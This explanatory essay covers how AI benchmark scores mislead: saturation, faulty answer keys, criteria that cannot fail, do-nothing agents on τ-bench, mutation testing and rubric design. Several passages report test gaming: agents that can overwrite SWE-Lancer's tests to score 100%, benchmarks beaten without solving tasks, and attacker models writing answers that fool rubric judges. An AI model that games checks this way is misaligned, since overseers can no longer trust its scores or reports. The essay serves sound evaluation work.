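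Using models to help check the repairs may have biased the new keys towards answers that models tend to give. There is no obvious sign that this favoured Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max, which gained about as much as the others.

### Scores above the ceiling

A score above the effective ceiling is a warning, because the model must be getting credit for answers that are wrong or that nobody could work out. Of the 300 GSM8K questions that Vendrow and colleagues checked, 27 were faulty. If an honest solver earned nothing on those, the ceiling would be 91%, but the average model scored 96.6%. Comparing its errors before and after the clean-up suggests that it matched the official answer on about 22 of the 27 faulty questions.

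The models may have memorised the answers, or they may have worked out what the question writers meant. Only one of the 27 had a usable question with a wrong key. The others were ambiguous, contradictory or badly constructed, and a solver can often guess the intended answer to such questions. If the models did so, g is large and the true ceiling is well above 91%.

Items with a clear question and a plainly wrong key are much more informative. A model that knows the subject should almost never match such a key, and one that guesses blindly among four options should match it a quarter of the time. On 20 such items, a blind guesser would match about five and would have less than a one in a thousand chance of matching 12 or more. A model that matches that many has probably seen the key or learned the same mistake from another source.

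Gema and colleagues compared scores on valid and faulty items in the seven MMLU subjects with the most errors. Models generally did worse on the faulty items, as they should. But in professional law and formal logic they sometimes did as well or better, which the researchers regard as possible evidence of memorisation. The law result is weak evidence, because MMLU's legal questions often assume US law without stating it, and a model that makes the same assumption can reach the expected answer without having memorised it.

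The auditors can also be wrong. Vendrow and colleagues compared their labels with MMLU-Redux on 100 shared questions and found one question where an MMLU-Redux expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Suspicious items therefore need a second review before anyone claims that a model was exposed to the answers.

### Is saturation good news?

Saturation is good news when the task is useful, the test is valid, the answer key is correct and the models did not learn the answers in advance. A model that scores 99% on sound word problems it has not seen before can solve word problems of that kind, even if the test can no longer rank it against other strong models.

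A near-perfect score does not show that a model is reliable. Vendrow and colleagues observe that developers often retire a benchmark when scores reach 90% to 95% and blame the remaining errors on the answer key. After the benchmarks were cleaned up, nearly every model they tested in early 2025 still made real mistakes on most of them. Some of these mistakes followed a pattern. In one kind of division problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often added one to an answer that was already a whole number, doing so 20% of the time when the right answer was prime.

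A model that answers all 274 cleaned GSM8K questions correctly could still have a true failure rate as high as 1.1%, or about 11,000 errors in a million answers. This limit follows from the same reasoning that gives the number of failures needed to rule out an ability.

### When a test can no longer rule out danger

Saturation is a much bigger problem for tests of dangerous capabilities. Developers often test a model on a task that is easier than the dangerous one. If the model fails the easier task even after they have tried hard to get its best performance, it probably can't do the harder one. If it passes, it may or may not be dangerous.

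Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that every model with the ability passes the test. If only 5% of harmless models pass, a pass raises that chance to 69%. If 95% of harmless models pass, it raises the chance to only 10.5%. A failure would be reassuring in either case, but there are none once every new model passes.

Anthropic encountered this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company's policy at the time tied safeguards to AI Safety Levels. To release the model at level 3, Anthropic had to rule out abilities in automated AI research that required level 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model had "roughly reached" the benchmark thresholds for ruling them out straightforwardly. gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026) quotes the card as saying that most of the automated evaluations were saturated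 and no longer useful for this purpose.

A test can stop being able to rule out danger while it still separates models. One of Anthropic's tasks measures how much faster a model can make a piece of code run. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, against a threshold of 100. *Claude Opus 4.6*, an outside summary, reports that with the standard scaffold the model achieved 190-fold and the later Claude Mythos Preview 399-fold. The scale has no maximum and clearly distinguishes the two models, but both are past the threshold.

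Anthropic based its decision mainly on staff impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and on an employee survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of the company's risk report, notes that the survey covered only 16 people. Staff who use the model every day may notice weaknesses that short benchmarks miss, but they work for the company that wants to release it and may all overlook the same problems. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random, answered independently and all agreed, as many as 17% of the wider staff could still have disagreed.

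The survey might also have produced the same result if the model had crossed the threshold. One way to test this would be to survey staff about several models without naming them, including some whose abilities are already known from other evidence. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi thought that Anthropic was right to release the model at level 3 but that its process for deciding was breaking down. Both can be true, because a decision based on weak evidence can still be right.

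Anthropic acknowledged that such assessments are difficult and subjective. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its compliance would not depend on these assessments. This changes the claim from "the model lacks the ability" to "the risk is acceptable even if the model has it". A capability test cannot provide the evidence the new claim needs about the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 moves further in this direction, with less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall risk.

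For biological risks, Anthropic also uses expert red teaming, in which specialists probe what the model can do, and uplift trials, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. Uplift trials give stronger evidence than a survey of opinions because the unaided group shows what people could have done anyway. But they are slower than automated tests, and small trials can miss a real effect. They can also reach a ceiling if everyone with access to the model completes the task.

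A more cautious option is to treat the ability as present whenever the tests cannot rule it out. Anthropic's 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not exclude a level-3 contribution to biological weapons development, so it released the model with level-3 safeguards. The drawback is that some models will have unnecessary safeguards.

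## Criteria that cannot fail

A criterion cannot fail if every response the evaluation could receive would meet it, including an empty reply, a refusal and a wrong answer. This is the opposite fault to that of a wrong answer key, which can deny a model credit for a right answer.

Suppose a rubric gives a point to any answer under 10,000 words, but the software cuts every answer off at 2,000. No answer can fail this criterion, so every model earns the point, and it doesn't help evaluate any of them.

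### No failures so far

Even if every response so far has met a criterion, later ones may fail it. If a share p of responses fail, the chance that 100 responses all pass is (1 − p)^100. That chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3%, so 100 passes are still consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. For n responses, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

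The rule assumes that later responses will resemble the earlier ones. If all 100 came from leading models, there may have been no bad responses among them, and a weaker model might fail the same criterion half the time. Collecting more passes from strong models would not rule that out.

If the grader rejects even one response that is known to be bad, and does so for the right reason, the criterion can fail. If the grader accepts the response, the criterion misses at least that fault. Finding out whether it misses every fault requires trying other bad responses or reading the grading code.

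### How criteria lose the ability to fail

Many criteria forbid something, so a model can fail them only by doing something. An empty reply never reveals another customer's address, gives dangerous advice or cancels the wrong flight. Zhu and colleagues found a related problem in WebArena, a test of agents on websites. Some of its tasks have no answer, and its AI judge accepts an empty reply to them as correct.

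A checker may also never examine the answer. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a case involving τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and can change a company's database. The grader runs the reference solution in the same environment to work out what the database should contain, and it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This doesn't affect the first grade, because the grader records the agent's result beforehand. But Chen's own software graded each session after it had ended, when the database already held the result of the reference solution, so it compared that result with itself.

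Chen's software marked the database as correct in 4,194 of 4,320 sessions. Replaying the agents' recorded actions on a clean database reduced that count to 2,883. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered some agents' scores by 24 points and others' by up to 34, so a different agent came first.

Sometimes a checker reads the answer, but all its test inputs have the same correct output. KernelBench tests programs for graphics chips by comparing their output with a reference program's output on random inputs. One of the functions it tests is relu(x − 2), which equals x − 2 when that is positive and zero otherwise. If the random inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the correct output is always zero, so a program that ignores its input and returns zero will pass.

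A grading script can count errors as passes if it sets the result to "pass" at the start and changes it only when a test reports a failure. If the tests crash or time out before reporting a failure, the result stays "pass".

Faults of this kind are easy to miss. Chen inserted 21 faults into each of three evaluation setups and ran a suite of eight checks on them. The suite detected 56 of the 63 combinations of fault and setup, but in all three setups it missed a fault that hid errors. This is probably because such a fault changes the result only when something goes wrong during grading, so a check has to cause an error on purpose to detect it. Giving graders a third option also helps. In *Veritas*, a study of AI-written graders, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let a grader return "pass", "fail" or no verdict, and counted a missing verdict as an error.

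A condition can also be true before the model starts. If the task is to mark an invoice as paid and the invoice is already paid, the model has nothing to do. SWE-bench includes such conditions deliberately, in its PASS_TO_PASS tests. If the benchmark gave credit for each test, an empty patch would score about 93% on an average item instead of zero.

A rubric criterion can be worded so loosely that almost any answer meets it. For example, almost any text on a company's finances meets the criterion "considers relevant factors", even if it gets every figure wrong. A wrong answer can fail a more specific criterion, such as "states that revenue fell by 12%".

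### What dead criteria do to a score

If a fraction d of the criteria are dead and a model meets a fraction q of the others, its score is

s = d + (1 − d)q

Suppose that four of ten criteria always pass. A model that meets half of the other six scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. A model that meets 70% of them scores 82%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the models has shrunk from 20 points to 12. The first model could reach a pass mark of 70% although it fails half of the criteria that can be failed. The ratio of the failure rates is still five to three, because they fall from 50% and 30% to 30% and 18%.

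Dead criteria also make the gap slightly harder to detect. With 500 independent criteria, 200 of them dead, the 12-point gap is 4.5 standard errors by the usual formula. Deleting the dead criteria raises the gap to 20 points, or 5.1 standard errors.

Under all-or-nothing grading, dead criteria have no effect as long as each item also has a live one. Where the grader gives partial credit, anyone who knows d can recover the true level:

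q = (s − d) / (1 − d)

For the second model, this gives (0.82 − 0.4)/0.6, or 70%. The correction is exact because every model passes the criteria that cannot fail. It does not work for criteria that only a model that gives no response is sure to pass, as in τ-bench.

### The do-nothing agent on τ-bench

The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks, and some of them ask for things the airline's rules forbid. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a set of conference slides by Zhu, gives the example of a customer who wants to cancel a ticket and get a refund. A good agent looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable and refuses, so the database should end up unchanged.

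An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, which is how the null agent that Zhu and colleagues ran passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50). It also passed 6% of the benchmark's retail tasks. An agent that dumped the whole database into its reply did slightly better, passing 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because on a few more tasks the grader only searched the reply for a short piece of text.

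For comparison, Zhu and colleagues cite an agent based on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, that scored 35%. But in the slides, the agent with 35% is o3-mini-high, and the GitHub page for *τ-bench* lists GPT-4o at 42%, which would put it ahead of the do-nothing agent.

That lead disappears on τ-bench's measure of reliability, which is how often an agent completes the same task several times in a row. GPT-4o falls from 42% for one success to 27.3% for two and 20% for four. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from 46% to 32.6% and 22.5%. The do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so it stays at 38% and beats both models once two successes are required.

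Some newer models also scored lower than an agent that does nothing. Princeton University's HAL leaderboard for *TAU-bench Airline* lists GPT-4.1 at 16% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%. At 16%, GPT-4.1 passed eight of the 50 tasks. It must therefore have failed at least 11 of the 19 tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, so an agent can evidently fail those tasks by acting.

### Why subtracting the baseline is not enough

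Correcting the scores by subtracting the do-nothing agent's 38 points from each would give GPT-4.1 a score of minus 22. The subtraction can also hide large differences between models, as with these two invented ones.

| | Tasks that doing nothing passes (of 19) | Other tasks (of 31) | Score | Score minus 38 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 19 | 6 | 50% | 12 points |
| Model B | 5 | 20 | 50% | 12 points |

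Model B completes 65% of the tasks that require some action, and model A completes 19%. Subtraction makes them look equal.

A similar correction is reasonable on multiple-choice tests, where a model that doesn't know the answer will probably guess. But a model that doesn't know the airline's rules may well make a change it shouldn't instead of doing nothing.

Programming models often propose changes to code that is already correct. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* describes FixedBench, a set of 200 SWE-bench Verified items with the correct fix already applied. The right response was to leave the code alone, apart from optional changes to tests and documentation, so an agent that did nothing would have scored 100%. The five models tested proposed unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

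Knowing when not to act is therefore a skill, and deleting the tasks that measure it would lose information. It is better to report two scores, one for the tasks that the null agent passes and one for the rest. The null agent would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so readers could see that it isn't a competent agent.

The two scores also need to be read together, because an instruction that raises the score for restraint can lower the score for useful work. ETH SRI, the Zurich research group behind FixedBench, tested models on bugs that an earlier agent had tried and failed to fix. The researchers told the models to repair the bug, or to abstain if it was already resolved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted an empty patch 70% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 94% of the time, although the code still needed repair.

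Evaluators can also change the tasks so that an agent fails if it gives no answer. *Navital Gym* (2026), a set of simulated office tasks from India, requires a customer-service agent to give a decision and a reason code, which the grader compares with the correct ones. An agent that refuses every refund without reading the order will not have the right reason code.

UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the code repository of Zhu and colleagues, now offers a patch for τ-bench that stops an agent that does nothing from scoring as high as 38%. The benchmark's creators have also released a successor, τ²-bench, with corrected code. Neither changes earlier published scores, so a τ-bench score means little unless the version is given. The patch also leaves other faults in place. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in their grading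 or instructions, and offers a version without them.

### Testing a grader with known answers

A tester can expose most of these faults by grading four kinds of response for which the correct result is known. The grader should process them as it does a model's responses, and the tester should record the verdict on each criterion as well as the total.

1. **A null agent.** Submit an empty reply, or the task's starting state with nothing changed. *Anchor* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, did this for all 300 of its tasks and got zero on every one. The failure must have the right cause. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests programming in a video-game engine, does not accept a failure that comes only from a faulty setup or an unrelated bug as evidence that the grader works.
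2. **A random answer.** Pick an option at random, always refuse, or always give the most common answer. *Navital Gym* sets a limit of 25% for agents that read nothing. On 50 tasks about Indian digital payments, its empty, always-refuse and most-common-answer agents solved zero, zero and two.
3. **A fluent but wrong answer.** Take a good response and break the thing that the criterion is supposed to check. Zhang and colleagues removed one added line from correct SWE-bench patches, and on other benchmarks they stopped the reference solution partway or corrupted one of its output files.
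4. **A reference solution.** This should get full marks, as it did on all 300 tasks in *Anchor*.

The pattern of verdicts on a single criterion suggests what is wrong with it.

| Null agent | Fluent but wrong answer | Reference solution | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Passes | The criterion works on these responses |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | The criterion may be unable to fail |
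| Passes | Fails | Passes | The criterion forbids a mistake, and silence avoids it |
| Fails | Passes | Passes | The criterion only checks that there is some kind of answer |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The answer key is wrong, the criterion is too strict or the grader is broken |

The fluent but wrong answer takes the most work to prepare, but the null agent can't replace it. The graders in *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, reject every empty session. A human audit of sessions on an earlier version of its tasks still found eight tasks with a wrong or unnecessary check. An agent could pass one of these tasks, joining an online meeting, without the passcode. A null agent never tries to join, so it could not have revealed this.

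The wrong answer also has to contain mistakes that a model might make. For example, *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which tests agents in changing environments, includes test responses that rely on outdated information. In *Anchor*, an agent can type any price into a purchase order. A grader that used that price would reward a false low one, so the benchmark calculates the cost from the vendors' actual offers.

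*Navital Gym* reports that a deliberately careless agent, which read everything but made two slips, scored 80% on its public tasks about India's goods and services tax. A score that high makes it hard to tell careful work from careless work, even if agents that read nothing do badly.

A reference solution is also a limited check on a grader because, as with SWE-bench, the grader may have been written to match it. *AGIBenchmark* treats a pass only as a sign that the solution and the grader are consistent. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to designing tasks, adds that a reference solution should reach the answer the way an agent would have to. If the solution to a diagnostic task goes straight to the fault without investigating, it may depend on something only its author knew.

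Zhang and colleagues test the individual checks inside a grader by deleting one and seeing whether the grade of any test response changes. If none does, the check may be redundant or dead, or the test responses may not include the mistake it was meant to catch. An AI judge could also reject a response once through random error, so it is safer to grade each test response several times.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

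Zhu and colleagues turned lessons like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew on 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers use, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. According to ddkang's summary for general readers, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, the checklist has 43 items in three groups, covering the tasks, the grading and the reporting of results.

Several items in UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* deal with criteria that cannot fail. The right answer should be too complex to guess, and the right final state too complex to reach through a trivial change. Listing every possible answer should not earn credit. If an outside service stops working, the evaluation should stop or handle the error properly. A benchmark should include a program that solves every task, and its creators should report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does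 nothing.

Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, got credit for reporting how a trivial agent performs. Its trivial agent was a search engine, which is more capable than an agent that does nothing. Eight of the ten came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design. The table gives the largest errors that the researchers measured themselves.

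| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without doing a job |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as a correct refusal | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
| KernelBench | The random test inputs vary too little | Scores are about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unreliable judge | Scores are 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
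| OSWorld, web browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

SWE-Lancer shows why testing a benchmark with a null agent and the reference solution is not enough. Human experts had checked its tests, correct solutions existed for its tasks, and an agent that did nothing would presumably have failed. But an agent with access to the test files could replace the tests with ones that always pass.

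The researchers also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader searched the database log for a particular command without checking that the command had run, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. For another type, agents passed in every trial run. This made the researchers suspicious, and they found that agents could reach the target by a shortcut. Removing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. Overall, the repairs reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points.

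How well a checklist works depends on what its users notice. The 2025 assessment found no exploitable faults in SWE-bench Verified and called its evaluation process secure. A year later, Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley obtained near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, without solving a single task (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026).

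### Criteria that every model passes

Deleting a criterion that every model passes is often sensible in a test of what models can do. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of healthcare tasks, drops a category if every agent passes every task in it, but keeps individual easy tasks in other categories.

A criterion that every current model passes can still detect when a later model gets worse. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) separates capability evals from regression evals. A capability eval measures what an agent can do well and should start with a low pass rate. A regression eval checks whether the agent can still do what it did before and should have a pass rate near 100%. Once an agent does very well on a capability eval, the eval's tasks can "graduate" to the regression suite.

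Suppose a customer-service agent passes all 200 tests of whether it protects other customers' addresses. By the rule of three, it could still fail about 1.5% of such tests in the long run. If a new version fails ten of the 200, the score drops by five points and the developers can see something has gone wrong. If they mixed the 200 tests with 800 tests of other abilities, the same ten failures would lower the total by only one point. The easy tests would also raise the capability score, as dead criteria do. Both are good reasons to report the two suites separately.

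A broken privacy test would give the same 200 out of 200, and would keep doing so after the agent began to leak addresses. Developers can rule this out by giving the grader a reply that contains another customer's address and confirming that the grader marks it as a failure. They should also run the tests on an agent that refuses to answer anything, which would pass every privacy test and be useless. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when it built tests for web search in its Claude app. Testing only whether the model searches when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything, so the team also included questions that the model should answer from memory.

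The known-bad replies should stay in the regression suite and be graded again whenever the grader changes, because an update can break a criterion that used to work.

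## Tests and rubrics that fail too rarely

A grader that rejects one known-bad response can still accept many other bad ones. For instance, a test suite might catch a patch that crashes but miss one that returns the wrong answer for empty input.

If a model answers a fraction q of the items correctly, and the grader accepts a fraction m of its wrong answers, its score is

s = q + (1 − q)m

A model that is right 60% of the time scores 70% if the tests accept a quarter of its wrong answers. So does a model that is right 50% of the time if the tests accept 40% of its wrong answers. A criterion that cannot fail raises every model's score in a predictable way, but the share of wrong answers that weak tests accept depends on the kinds of mistake each model makes. Weak tests can therefore change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

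### Mutation testing

Mutation testing estimates how many mistakes a set of tests would miss. The tester plants small bugs in a correct program, one at a time, and counts how many the tests catch. Each altered copy of the program is called a mutant.

The function below calculates a library fine of $2 for each day a book is late, up to a maximum of $20.

```python
def late_fee(days):
    if days <= 0:
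        return 0
    return min(2 * days, 20)
```

Suppose it has two tests. A book returned a day early should cost nothing, and a book returned three days late should cost $6. The correct function passes both. The tester then runs them on five mutants.

| Change | Fine for −1 days (should be 0) | Fine for 3 days (should be 6) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | 1 | 6 | Caught |
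| `2 * days` becomes `2 + days` | 0 | 5 | Caught |
| `min` becomes `max` | 0 | 20 | Caught |
| `20` becomes `21` | 0 | 6 | Missed |
| `<=` becomes `<` | 0 | 6 | Missed |

*Test vs Mutant* (2026) defines the mutation score as the share of mutants that make the tests fail. Here it is three out of five, or 60%. The tests miss the mutant with the higher maximum because neither involves a large fine. A third test, checking that 15 days costs $20, would catch it.

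No test can catch the last mutant, because it runs a different line of code when a book is returned exactly on time but still sets the fine to zero. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and try to leave such mutants out of the count. Leaving this one out raises the score to 75%, or to 100% with the third test. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that no general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, although they usually make up a negligible share of mutants.

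The two original tests run every line of the function, so their coverage (the share of the code they run) is already 100%. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites research showing that coverage only weakly predicts how well tests find faults, and that tests that catch more mutants also tend to catch more real bugs.

In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in the reference solutions of SWE-bench Verified. Simple changes like those in the table passed the tests on only 50 of the 500 items. They also showed a language model the tests and asked it for plausible but wrong variants that would probably pass. At least one such variant passed on 380 items. With the two methods combined, at least one wrong solution passed on 385 items, or 77%.

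This does not mean that the tests accept 77% of bad patches, since the language model had ten tries per item and could see the tests, which agents taking the benchmark cannot. Some of the variants may also be harmless, because another language model did much of the screening for variants that behave the same as the code they were made from. Only 211 items got new tests that passed all the researchers' checks.

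One of the gaps was in Django, a framework for building websites. The reference solution changes how one function writes special characters and updates a second function that reads them. The official tests check only the first function, so an agent's patch passed even though it left the second one broken.

### How stronger tests changed scores

An early example is EvalPlus, which Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per HumanEval item from about 10 to 764. ChatGPT wrote about 30 test inputs for each item, and a program altered these to produce hundreds more. A reference solution supplied the correct outputs.

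One task asks for a sorted list of the elements that two lists share. ChatGPT's solution passed the original tests even though it sorted the elements and then put them into a set, a data structure that does not preserve order.

GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% (145 of 164 items) to 76.2% (125 items). At least 39 of its solutions were therefore wrong, and the original tests had accepted 20 of them. Two open models also overtook ChatGPT, but by only two and six items, so the new ranking is much less certain than the drop in scores. Eighteen of the 164 original reference solutions also turned out to be defective.

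Liu and colleagues also tested how well mutation testing works. They cut the new suite down to about 11 tests per item, keeping enough to catch every planted bug that the full suite caught. GPT-4 scored 82.9% on this smaller suite, which caught only nine of the 20 wrong solutions. A suite chosen to catch other models' wrong solutions caught 16. Planted bugs are a reasonable start, but it helps to add real mistakes from a range of models.

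SWE-bench has had similar repairs. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, used GPT-4o to write extra tests and reviewed cases where an agent's patch and the reference solution gave different results. One item from the plotting library seaborn requires a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data. The original test uses data with missing values in both x and y. An IBM agent's patch passed that test but failed when only x had a missing value. In SWE-bench Verified, they found 26 items with inadequate tests. The original tests had accepted 584 patches for those items, 92 of which were wrong.

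Zhu and colleagues describe the effect as errors in 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions. That figure reflects 11 of 45 entries changing rank, and the new tests caused only part of the change. The UTBoost team had also repaired the software that reads test results from log files, and that repair alone exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches. Most scores changed little. The leading agent fell from 55% to 53.6% and tied with the runner-up, which fell from 54.2%. In total, the team found 169 wrongly accepted patches, an average of fewer than four per agent.

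*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to a coding benchmark to cover code that the original tests never ran, then used plausible wrong patches to find remaining gaps. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 agents (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, while the runner-up's fell from 77.4% to 65.4%, which put it in first. If the new verdicts are right, the original tests had accepted 44% of the leading agent's wrong answers and 35% of the runner-up's, which is why the runner-up overtook it.

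Stronger tests can also reject correct work. A manual review found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 items demanded details specific to the reference solution, and the researchers corrected those tests. Leaving out the 53 items reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2%. Other rejections are debatable. On one Django item, 25 patches failed because they did not convert a password to text, which matters only if someone supplies a password that isn't already text.

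*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes PatchDiff, a method that compared 877 accepted patches with the reference solutions and flagged 260 for behaving differently. Reviewers examined 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect, four correct and 51 uncertain. Li and colleagues cite a finding that 29.6% of accepted patches are incorrect, but that figure matches the share PatchDiff flagged, and most of the flagged patches have not been shown to be wrong.

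Adding tests helps only if they are different enough from the existing ones. KernelBench, the graphics-chip benchmark, varies the numbers in its test inputs but not the arrays' sizes or layout in memory. A program that works only for that size and layout can pass any number of these tests. This weakness explains the 31-point overestimate that Zhu and colleagues found when they re-examined a published collection of programs.

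### Discrimination

For a rubric, a convenient measure is discrimination, the pass rate of strong responses minus the pass rate of weak ones:

D = p_strong − p_weak

An item's slope in item response theory describes much the same property. The table shows three criteria, each applied to 100 strong and 100 weak responses.

| Strong responses that pass | Weak responses that pass | Discrimination | What to do |
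|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 | Remove it from the ranking, but keep it as a regression test if a failure would matter |
| 90% | 40% | 0.5 | Keep it, after checking what it rewards |
| 30% | 60% | −0.3 | Read the responses, then repair or delete it |

The negative value is too far from zero to be chance, since its standard error is about 0.07. The criterion may rely on an outdated answer, or reward a simple "yes" where the right answer is "it depends". But strong models can also be worse at something that matters, such as keeping to a word limit. Deleting the criterion would then hide a real weakness, so the negative value alone doesn't justify deleting it.

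A criterion that no response meets also has a discrimination of 0. It may be impossible to meet, or it may be too hard for the models tested but useful for separating future ones. A reference solution that meets the criterion would show that it can be met.

### Building a rubric from pass rates

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, use discrimination to help build rubrics automatically. For each task, they took five responses from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and three from a weak one, Llama 3.1 8B. An AI judge graded every response three times on each criterion. The method then has three stages:

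1. **Select.** A language model drafts five rubrics, and the software keeps the one whose criteria have the highest average discrimination.
2. **Add.** The software takes useful criteria from the other drafts, ignoring any that every response passed, and adds criteria for any part of the task that the rubric doesn't cover. A model then writes deliberately bad responses, as well as one that tries to meet every criterion. A reviewer model, which sees the task but not the rubric, looks for faults and omissions in these responses. Those that the rubric missed become new criteria.
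3. **Prune.** The software deletes criteria with a discrimination below −0.10, and any that a language model thinks a weak or evasive response could meet.

The second and third stages then run again. The researchers tested the rubrics by using them to rank responses from eight other models, several newer than GPT-5.1, and comparing the rankings with those from expert-written rubrics. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

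| Stage | Average rank correlation with expert rubrics | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Draft with the highest discrimination | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| After adding criteria | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After pruning | 0.408 | 26.7 |

A second round raised the correlation to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. Selecting a draft by discrimination added very little. The largest single gain, from 0.362 to 0.388, came from criteria based on the deliberately bad responses. Pruning also helped, but it combines two rules, so the results don't show how much of its gain came from discrimination.

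The final agreement with experts is still modest. The researchers recommend that human experts always review the rubrics.

Five strong and three weak responses are also very few for deciding which criteria to delete. Even if both models meet a criterion 90% of the time and the judge makes no mistakes, the measured discrimination will fall below −0.10 about 30% of the time, usually because a strong response happened to fail while all three weak ones passed. Collecting more responses would reduce this error, but grading the same eight again would not.

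### Responses that meet the wording but not the intent

A criterion can separate ordinary responses well and still be easy to exploit. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer. A judge using it might give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows only 30 days.

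The researchers look for such weaknesses with three models. An attacker reads a criterion and writes a response meant to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. A judge scores the response from 0 to 10. A verifier, which is shown neither the score nor the attacker's strategy, decides whether the response violates that purpose. The "verified fool rate" is the share of attacks that score at least 7 and that the verifier confirms as violations.

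With 500 attacks per criterion, the fool rate for the original PReMISE rubrics was 46.4%. A repair model then proposed edits, such as a clause on what not to reward, a cap on the score, or an observable condition in place of an abstract one. The researchers accepted an edit only if it lowered the fool rate on separate data without reducing agreement between judges. The fool rate fell to 36.0%. On the final test, agreement slipped from 0.531 to 0.519, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Without the agreement requirement, the fool rate fell to 29.9% and agreement to 0.488.

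More than a third of the attacks therefore still worked on the rubrics repaired under the limit. The repairs also did not make the judge more accurate on ordinary responses. Using the rubrics, it correctly predicted which of two responses people preferred 65.0% of the time before the repairs and 64.9% afterwards. The fool rates are approximate, because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the violations that the verifier reported in a calibration test. A stronger attacker might find weaknesses that this one missed.

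### When discrimination misleads

Discrimination is reliable only if the responses labeled "strong" are better than those labeled "weak". Tkachenko and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model may sometimes write the better response, and they reduce this risk by choosing two models that are far apart in ability. But a criterion that separates GPT-5.1 from a small older model may not separate two leading models. Their test on newer models partly addresses this problem.

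If developers keep only the criteria on which model A beats model B, the rubric will favour model A, so using it to compare the two is circular. A fair comparison needs models that were not used to choose the criteria.

Testing a rubric with planted mistakes doesn't require deciding which model is stronger, because a good response is certain to be better than a copy of it with one fact or step broken. This is mutation testing applied to a rubric and, as with code, the planted mistakes may differ from the real ones.

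A difference in response length can also produce high discrimination. Suppose that 95% of long responses and 25% of short ones meet a criterion, whichever model wrote them. If the strong model writes long responses 90% of the time and the weak model only 20%, their pass rates are 88% and 39%. The discrimination is 0.49, although the models do equally well at any length.

Comparing responses of similar length can reveal that a criterion favors longer responses, but not whether they deserve the credit, since they may contain more useful information. Adding empty sentences to a failing response is a more direct check. If the response then passes, the criterion is rewarding length. Adding headings or a more confident tone without changing the content tests for style in the same way.

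To deal with this problem, Roy and colleagues keep a criterion only if the response people prefer scores higher on it often enough. They note that length may separate many pairs of responses even though people prefer the longer one only about half the time. Filtering criteria this way raised the judge's accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. The filter offers less protection where people prefer longer or more polished answers.

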